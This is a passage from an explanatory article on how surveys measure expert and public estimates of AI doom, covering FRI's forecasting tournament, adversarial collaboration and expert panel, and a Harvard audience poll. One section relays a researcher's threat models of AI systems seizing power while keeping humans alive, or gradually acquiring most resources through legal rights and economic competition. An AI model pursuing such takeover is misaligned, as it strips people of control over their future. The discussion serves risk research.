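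Based on a view he formed in 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the research question. Only 11 of 19 did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but acknowledged that it also cast doubt on his prediction. Nobody had surveyed those researchers in 2017, so there is no earlier result to compare with this one.

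### The same forecasters, two outcomes

To find out what the definition alone does, it helps to ask the same people about two outcomes while keeping the cause, deadline and response format the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022. Participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and of extinction caused by AI, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

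| Group and deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe divided by extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |

The outcomes are different, so a consistent person should usually give them different probabilities, and this isn't a framing effect. An AI expert with a typical view could truthfully report a p(doom) of 3% or 12% for the same century, depending on which outcome they count as doom. In superforecasters' forecasts for 2030, the choice of outcome changes the number a hundredfold.

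The ratio falls as the deadline gets later, perhaps because forecasters think AI could help kill many people fairly soon but would need decades to become able to kill nearly everyone. So no single factor converts an estimate for one outcome into an estimate for the other.

The choice of outcome can change which danger looks greater. Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). The choice can also change how much two groups seem to disagree. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%, and the chance of extinction at 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%.

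So far there is little reason to prefer either group's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, but none of those questions could test a forecast for 2100.

Neither of the tournament's outcomes covers disempowerment without mass death. Hadshar lists Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 next to the extinction figures, but warns that Ord's deadline is later and that his definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is strictly broader than extinction.

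### Concerned and skeptical forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023 to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. The eleven "skeptical" participants, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organizers recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community, and expected them to put the chance above 10%.

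The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world's annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion.

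The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why their estimates stayed so far apart. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three credited growing attention to AI risk from the public and policymakers rather than anything the skeptics had told them.

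The gap looks very different for other outcomes and deadlines. The table covers six bad outcomes. Three are kinds of extinction (through human misuse, by an AI's intention or by accident), one is a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level, and two are kinds of widespread misery (through human misuse or through AI acting without human direction).

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Difference in points | Ratio |
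|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize the top and bottom rows. The groups nearly agree in the bottom row, but it differs from the top row in both the range of outcomes and the deadline. The third row partly separates the two effects. Broadening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6, but widens the difference from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline then reduces both. So whether broader outcomes bring the groups together depends on whether one compares their estimates by ratio or by difference.

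To fully separate the effect of the longer deadline from that of the broader outcomes, FRI would also have needed estimates for extinction or collapse within 1,000 years. If the concerned group had said 22% and the skeptics 5%, the longer deadline alone would have cut the ratio from 167 to 4.4, about as much as the broader outcomes did. If the concerned group had said 22% but the skeptics 0.2%, the ratio would still have been 110, and the broader outcomes would account for most of the drop.

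The two groups nearly agree in the bottom row, but they disagree about what will go wrong and when. The concerned group's median for an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. The skeptics were more worried about misery, defined as average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country. They gave a 4% chance to misery caused by human misuse of AI, compared with the concerned group's 2%, and a 2.5% chance to misery that AI causes without human direction, compared with 1%. Neither misery nor a halved population has to be permanent to count. The concerned group also placed most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole millennium.

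### The takeovers FRI left out

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) definition of an existential catastrophe does not include disempowerment. In a comment on FRI's summary of the project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the AI existential catastrophes he expects. In his view, AIs that seize power will probably keep some humans alive, and the economy will grow enormously. Humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have had, but the outcome wouldn't meet FRI's definition because more than a million people would be alive and the economy would be huge.

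Greenblatt also described a peaceful version of AI takeover, in which AIs gain legal rights, compete in the economy and gradually acquire most of its resources. He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad this would be. He estimated that someone who gives AI takeover a 40% chance should answer FRI's question with about 10%. The concerned group doesn't seem to have shared his expectations, since its median for over 60% of humanity dying was higher than its median for existential catastrophe.

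FRI replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity's potential had been destroyed. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. FRI's thresholds for population and output leave less room for interpretation, but they exclude what some safety researchers fear most. A question about disempowerment includes it but leaves respondents to decide what counts as disempowerment.

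FRI asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". These dates aren't forecasts of doom, because some participants didn't consider displacement bad, and the question didn't exclude cases where humans choose to rely on AI advisers.

### When a respondent's own definition moves

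Even when a definition is precise, people may notice different parts of it at different times. One skeptic in the collaboration went from 0.1% to 0.3% and then to 0.2% within two months, while FRI's definition stayed the same. The increase came partly from realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last humans died in 2120 or 2220. The decrease came after the skeptic worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean the deaths of at least 85% of the population. Other considerations also played a part, including warnings from AI developers.

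A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% for a different reason. After the discussions, this person put more weight on takeovers that leave humans alive, giving them about 10%. The participant had changed their mind about what AI would do, not about what the question meant. If FRI had asked about takeover of any kind, the answer might have stayed at 65%.

With a vaguer question, a person's reading could change far more. Suppose a respondent sees three possible outcomes that might count as "extinction or permanent disempowerment":

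- a 5% chance of extinction
- an 8% chance that hostile AIs take over and keep people under their control
- a 20% chance that friendly AIs run the world and people live well without being in charge

In the first wave of a panel survey, a hypothetical researcher takes disempowerment to mean something violent and answers 5% + 8% = 13%. Over the next year, she reads several essays arguing that losing control is a catastrophe even if life is pleasant. She expects the same futures as before, but now also counts those in which friendly AIs are in control, and answers 33%. The organizers would see a rise of 20 points, although neither the question's wording nor her forecast had changed.

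In symbols, let *p*ᵢ be her probability for outcome *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if she counts it as doom and 0 if she doesn't. Ignoring random error, her answer is the sum of *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. With a second subscript for the wave, the change between waves is:

*y*₂ − *y*₁ = Σ *c*ᵢ₁(*p*ᵢ₂ − *p*ᵢ₁) + Σ (*c*ᵢ₂ − *c*ᵢ₁)*p*ᵢ₂

The first sum is the change in what she expects, measured by her old definition. The second is the change due to her new definition. Here the first sum is zero and the second is 20 points, so measurement invariance fails even though the question's wording is the same.

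The two parts can also work against each other. If she starts with the broad reading, she answers 33%. By the next wave, alarming news might have doubled her estimates for extinction and hostile takeover to 10% and 16%, but if she has also decided that life under friendly AIs isn't doom, she answers 26%. The higher estimates add 13 points to her answer, and the narrower definition takes away 20.

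AI safety researchers read the same essays and attend the same events, so many of them are likely to change their definitions in the same direction at once. At the 2026 Summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power. If that worry spreads, more respondents may start to count a permanent human dictatorship as disempowerment. If a fifth of a panel added to their definition an outcome they consider 20% likely, the panel's mean would rise by four percentage points, more than the gap between AI Impacts' general and control questions in 2023.

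## A Harvard audience asked before and after an event

On March 11, 2026, people at a public event at Harvard University answered the same p(doom) question twice, about an hour apart. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent about 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

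Kestin and Soares also ran the survey. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they report that about 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered before the event and 113 after it. They matched the answers of the 89 people who responded both times, which makes the survey a small panel with two waves.

### The question and its ranges

The p(doom) question was AI Impacts' general question with an added instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven labeled ranges. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint.

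| Range | Label | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Respondents also rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5, gave their occupation, and said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the event, they also said how much they had heard about the arguments before that day.

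### Answers rose, mostly among newcomers

| 89 matched respondents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Chose 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

On the p(doom) question, 54 people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one. Kestin and Soares tested this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the total for increases with the total for decreases. The ranks of the 35 changes add up to 630, so the decreases would total about 315 if increases and decreases were equally likely. They totaled only 73, and a difference that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

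The paper also gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This means the data are 3,734 times as likely if each change has an 83% chance of being upward (29 of 35) as if it has a 50% chance. The ratio overstates the evidence because the 83% comes from the same data. By this method, even two decreases among the self-described experts give a ratio of 4 to 1. Still, chance clearly doesn't explain why most changes were upward.

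People who had heard less about the arguments were more likely to raise their answers:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Higher | Lower | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events mainly change the views of newcomers. That is plausible, but they asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might then say she had previously heard "a little", even if she would have said "a moderate amount" on arrival. This would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

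### What an hour rules out

The same 89 people answered the same question twice, about an hour apart, which removes several explanations that make other surveys hard to interpret. The question had no deadline that could have drawn closer, and there was hardly any time for news about AI to reach the audience.

This leaves the event itself as the likely cause. But the event could have raised the answers without making anyone think AI more dangerous.

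### The same words after a talk

The talk may have changed how people understood the question. The question mentions "future AI advances", which some attendees might have pictured as better chatbots before the talk. Soares talked about superintelligence, a machine better than humans at every mental task, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who had thought of doom as everyone dying may also have started to count a future in which machines are in charge.

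The instruction to assume that companies proceed unimpeded was especially easy to reinterpret. Soares called for a halt to the development of superintelligence and complained that many people misread the book's title as a prediction, when it starts with "If". Suppose a man in the audience sees a 50% chance that companies proceed unimpeded, a 70% risk of doom if they do and a 20% risk if governments step in. At the door he skims over the instruction and gives his overall estimate:

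0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%

He therefore chooses 40–60%. After an hour-long event on whether to stop AI development, he notices that the question assumes nobody will stop it, and chooses 60–80%. The midpoint of his answer has risen 20 percentage points, though his beliefs haven't changed.

The talk could even make him more hopeful. If it persuades him that governments will probably act, leaving only a 30% chance that companies proceed unimpeded, his overall estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%. The survey would still show a rise from 50% to 70%.

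Researchers in health and education call this problem response shift. For example, a treatment can change what patients mean by a good quality of life, so their scores before and after it aren't comparable. One remedy is a "then-test", in which people are asked after the treatment to rate how things were before it. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* describes the response shift as the difference between the then-test and the original answer. At Harvard, the organizers could have asked, "As you understand the question now, what would your answer have been before the event?" The man in the example would say 60–80%, which would show that the whole 20 points came from his new reading of the question.

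Then-tests have their own errors. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, found that faulty memory probably affects the answers. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* concludes that the method trades some biases for others. Memory should be less of a problem after an hour than after a hospital stay, but a person who wants to look open-minded could still exaggerate how skeptical she used to be.

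### Pleasing the speaker

People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel expected to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymous polling reduces but doesn't eliminate it.

They also found that people who raised their probability tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29, and they take this as evidence that beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence, since people may also feel more confident if they have settled on a new reading of the question or think they have learned the right answer.

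A control group would help more. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public gave a p(doom) before and after reading one of eleven arguments. One of the eleven was a decoy, the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, and its overall results were much like those of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising probabilities.

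In the main round of that experiment, 20% of people raised their answers, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. At Harvard the figures were 33%, 7% and 61%. About the same share of people changed their answers in both cases, but at Harvard a much larger share of the changes were increases. If careless answers at Harvard were as likely to go up as down, they can explain only about six of the 29 increases, because only six people lowered their answers. Some real persuasion seems the most likely explanation for the other 23 increases, which came from about a quarter of the sample.

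The rise in answers is more surprising because Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument in an early round, 21 people lowered their answers and only 7 raised them. The difference may be that Soares could reply on the spot.

### Regression to the mean and missing people

Regression to the mean is a smaller worry. Random error makes some people's first answers too low or too high, and their second answers tend to be closer to the middle. If Kestin and Soares had studied only people with low first answers, the average would probably have risen even without the talk. But they kept everyone who answered twice, and the first average was in the middle of the scale, so rises from the bottom and falls from the top should roughly cancel. They also found that people's first answers did not significantly predict who moved. The problem would return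 if someone used the data to show that the talk won over skeptics, because a person who starts at "under 5%" can't go any lower.

It is harder to rule out that people leaving early inflated the mean rise. Forty people answered only the first survey, and another 24 answered only the second. Some of the 40 may have left because they found the talk unconvincing, while others may just have ignored the second survey. The paper doesn't report their answers. If none of them would have changed their answer, the mean rise among all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel out the rise, the 40 would have had to lower their answers by 14 points on average, which seems unlikely because only six of the 89 people who answered both surveys lowered theirs.

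### What wide ranges do to a change

The survey shows no change when someone moves from 41% to 59%, because both answers fall in the 40–60% range. A move from 39% to 41% crosses into a new range and counts as a rise of 20 points when each range is represented by its midpoint. At the low end, a person can more than triple her estimate from 6% to 19% without leaving her range, while a move from 4% to 6% counts as a rise of 10 points.

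The ranges also overlap at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which are popular round numbers. A respondent who thinks the risk is exactly 40% can choose 20–40% before the talk and 40–60% after it, so their answer rises by 20 points even though their view hasn't changed.

Averages suffer less than individual answers. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly within ranges of width *w*, and everyone's belief rises by the same amount *d*, which is smaller than *w*. A fraction *d*/*w* of people cross into the next range, and each of them counts as having risen by *w*:

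mean recorded change = (*d*/*w*) × *w* = *d*

Ranges 20 points wide give the right average change, but they can't show whether a few people changed their minds a lot or many changed them slightly. If everyone's estimate rose by 6.4 points, 32% of people would appear to rise by 20 points and the other 68% would appear not to have changed. At Harvard, 33% chose a higher range the second time. The 54 people who chose the same range twice may therefore include many who became somewhat more worried, or none.

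The median is worse affected. Kestin and Soares emphasize its rise from 50% to 70%, which is three times the rise in the mean. As in AI Impacts' survey, a few people can make the median jump. Here it rises 20 points as soon as 45 of the 89 people choose 60% or higher.

Offering ranges can also change people's answers. AI Impacts found that first answers were substantially lower when people clicked on ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard ranges could instead raise answers, because they put everything under 5% in one option and the middle option of the seven is "roughly a coin flip", which is tempting for anyone who has no idea.

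### Why the audience started so high

Before the talk, the audience's mean answer was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who got AI Impacts' general question in 2023. After the talk, the audience's median answer was 70%. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so only about one in twenty researchers answered above 70%. Kestin and Soares list five differences that may explain the gap, two of which could be tested with split ballots.

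| Difference | Harvard | AI Impacts | Can a split ballot test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People who chose to attend the talk | Researchers who accepted a vague invitation | No |
| Population | Mostly people working outside academia or retired | AI researchers | No |
| Assumption | Companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Yes |
| Response format | Seven ranges | Any number | Yes |
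| Date | March 2026 | 2023 | No |

Self-selection probably matters a great deal. *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), Harvard University's announcement for the event, gave the book's subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The global priorities question supports this explanation because earlier polls used the same wording for its statement. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard respondents agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither the "unimpeded" assumption nor the p(doom) ranges can explain those gaps.

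The assumption is unlikely to account for the whole gap in p(doom) either. If a researcher's overall estimate is 16.2% and she thinks there is no risk when someone intervenes, she would have to put the chance that companies proceed unimpeded at only 32% for her estimate under that assumption to reach 50.5% (0.32 × 50.5% ≈ 16.2%). If she thinks some risk remains even when someone intervenes, that chance would have to be lower still.

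Converting answers to midpoints also has a limited effect. Sorting the researchers' answers into the Harvard ranges would raise their median from 5% to 12.5%, because 5% falls in the 5–20% range. But no number is more than 10 points from the midpoint of its range, so the mean could rise by at most 10 points, which is less than the 34-point gap. This calculation doesn't show how the researchers would have answered if they had seen the ranges.

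The effect of the event's date is hard to judge because opinion has changed differently across political groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If the Harvard audience was mostly liberal, as seems likely, a similar audience might have given lower answers in 2023.

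To test whether the "unimpeded" instruction and the response format affected answers, the organizers could have randomly assigned people at the door to one of four versions of the question, with or without the instruction and with either ranges or a blank for a number. The 129 people who took the first survey would have been enough to detect only large effects. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference in average answers between the half with the instruction and the half without it would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could easily miss an effect smaller than about 10 points.

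## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated questions to the same experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends its members a new survey about once a month. FRI plans to follow several hundred people for three years, whereas the Harvard survey followed 89 people for an hour. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found only one earlier group of AI experts whose answers had been matched over time, drawn from respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

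Asking the same experts the same questions over time could show whether they are changing their minds about p(doom). But FRI seems to have asked its questions about catastrophe only once. The first question it repeated from the panel's opening wave was about AI's overall importance.

### Who is on the panel

The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

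FRI looked for people whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies and think tanks. Of the 4,013 candidates, 280 (7%) had completed a survey by the time of the first report. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. FRI gives these respondents less weight to compensate. The weighting hardly changed the results of the first three waves, but none of those waves asked about mass death, a question on which the weighting could matter more.

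The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by only 4% between the second and the third.

### How FRI defines and scores its questions

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Most come with background information, the latest known figure and a rule for deciding the answer. For a question about scores on a mathematics test, for instance, panelists learned which problems counted, who would report the result and what would happen if the test changed.

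The rules allow FRI to reward accuracy. For yes-or-no events it uses the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely and says so expects a score of:

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

If she says 20% instead, her expected score is 0.10, which is worse than if she answers honestly. This incentive doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to reward the people who predicted it. FRI can award prizes only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best.

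FRI intends to ask some questions every year and others only once. Murphy and colleagues see the chance to "improve and adjust" questions before repeating them as an advantage of a long-running panel. But changing a question, or the background information shown with it, can make it harder to measure whether experts have changed their minds. In an early wave, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Panelists had seen a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the source study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by multiplying the current figure by nine would forecast about 37% after seeing the new one.

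### The first repeated question

The writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale" ranks technologies by their effect on society. FRI uses six levels, from 5 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10. In Wave 1 (summer 2025), panelists divided 100% among the levels according to how large they expected AI's net impact to be by the end of 2040. FRI repeated the question in Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026).

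To summarize each person's answer, one can multiply every level by its probability and add up the results. A person who gives level 7 a 20% chance, level 8 a 50% chance and level 9 a 30% chance has an expected level of 8.1. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these means:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
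| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

FRI calculated the changes for experts and superforecasters from the 264 people who answered both times, so people joining or leaving the panel can't have caused those changes. These 264 people are about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the early waves.

The rises are probably too large to be chance. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. At least about 200 of the 264 participants are experts, because the panel has only about 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the mean change is therefore at most 0.9 / √200 ≈ 0.06 for experts and about 0.12 for superforecasters, in each case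 less than a third of the group's rise.

Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. In nine months, about a quarter of participants moved by more than a whole level, the distance from credit cards to electricity. Most of these moves cancelled out. Many panelists may have changed their minds in opposite directions, or they may never have had a firm view and picked different numbers each time. Two waves of answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

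FRI also reports that the share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. This makes the change look more dramatic, but a tiny shift in probabilities can alter which level is most likely. If an expert gives level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 35% chance, moving one percentage point from level 7 to level 8 changes her most likely level but raises her expected level by only 0.01.

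Both waves were about AI's impact at the end of 2040, so the nine months between them don't by themselves give a consistent person a reason to change her answer, as they can when the question is about the risk of doom before a fixed date. It is less certain that the wording stayed the same, because FRI reports repeating the question but doesn't say whether the text and background material were identical. The examples it gave for levels 7 to 10 in 2026 match those in the original question, which is reassuring, but even small differences could matter. For example, Murphy and colleagues' summary illustrates level 9 with the printing press, which isn't among the question's own examples. Someone could easily think AI will matter more than the printing press but less than agriculture.

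Even if the rise is entirely real, it doesn't show that p(doom) rose, because level 10 covers any event that alters the fate of the planet, whether that is a cure for every disease or the end of the human race. Suppose a panelist gives level 10 a 10% chance in both waves. In 2025 she has in mind an 8% chance of something wonderful and a 2% chance of extinction, and in 2026 she reverses the two figures. Her p(doom) has quadrupled from 2% to 8%, but her answer is still 10%.

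This question is also an exception in a survey that mainly asks for precise forecasts. FRI will never resolve the question because the levels are a matter of opinion, and it offered prizes only for well-explained answers.

### A share of votes or a probability

Wave 1 also had a question about how fast AI will progress by the end of 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film rights.

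FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The first version of the report nevertheless stated that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post with several later additions. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, Bouchard pointed out, doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Another forum writer, titotal, then worked through the problem in detail and found that FRI had mixed up three questions:

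- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that panelists will choose "rapid"?
- What share of panelists will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked for the share of panelists, but described the question in a footnote as being about the probability of their choice and reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

To see how much this matters, let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *h* be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *f* the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect on average is:

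*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If she believes that *p* = 20%, *h* = 80% and *f* = 10%, this comes to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. But the most likely result is that progress isn't rapid and 10% of the panel choose "rapid". So she could reasonably answer 10%, 20% or 24%, depending on which question she thinks she is answering.

FRI scores this kind of forecast by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, so her best answer is 24%. In percentage points, she expects a squared error of 784 if she answers 24, 800 if she answers 20 and 980 if she answers 10. Probably few panelists did this calculation during the survey.

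The share matches the probability if she expects the whole panel to agree in 2030, because *h* is then 100% and *f* is 0%. The more disagreement she expects, the less her answer depends on how likely she thinks rapid progress is. In the example, raising *p* by ten points would raise her answer by only seven. If she came to think that the panel is easily impressed, so that *f* rose from 10% to 20%, her answer would rise by eight points even though *p* stayed the same. In a repeated survey, this would look like a change of mind about AI.

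One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, but agreed to add that each was the chance of a scenario being the "best match". Nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid", but FRI can count how many panelists say it was, so it can pay people for accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. After further discussion with titotal, FRI corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panelists.

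The correction fixes the description but leaves the data unchanged. A superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. Suppose everyone held the beliefs in the example, but a third answered 10% and the rest answered 24%. The mean would be about 19%. If FRI then repeated the question in clearer words and everyone gave the average share they expected, the mean would rise to 24% even though no one's beliefs had changed.

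This was only one of 18 questions in the first three waves, and the report's main findings don't depend on it. It is still a warning to anyone who designs similar surveys. FRI's researchers had written the question and could take as long as they liked to read it, while panelists had to keep it in mind through more than two pages of scenarios.

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for very little progress. Bouchard worried that this would make fast progress seem normal. The report's author replied that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the closest match, and that some panelists had thought AI could already do everything in it. People who disagreed this much about what AI could do in 2025 may also have disagreed about how much further it had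 to go.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

FRI used the slow and rapid scenarios again in Wave 9, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, this time as conditions. Panelists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one caused by AI. FRI defines a global catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for AI. The figures without a condition come from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives none for 2100.

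| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No condition | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

FRI's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve.

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. FRI also divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

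The same wave included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts' median for AI causing a disaster by 2050 was therefore 62% or 2%, depending on how bad the disaster had to be. The public's median may be lower than the experts' because the question covered accidents and cyberattacks as well as killer robots, and experts probably know more about how widely companies and governments use AI in critical systems.

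FRI's threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in its 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance. The panel's new figure of 2% doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are made up of different people. For example, many of the tournament's experts specialized in AI risk, while the panel also includes economists.

Asking for estimates both with and without a condition is one of the best features of Wave 9, because it could help to explain a later change. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the median answers for 2050 would fit together if experts gave rapid progress a 25% chance:

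0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

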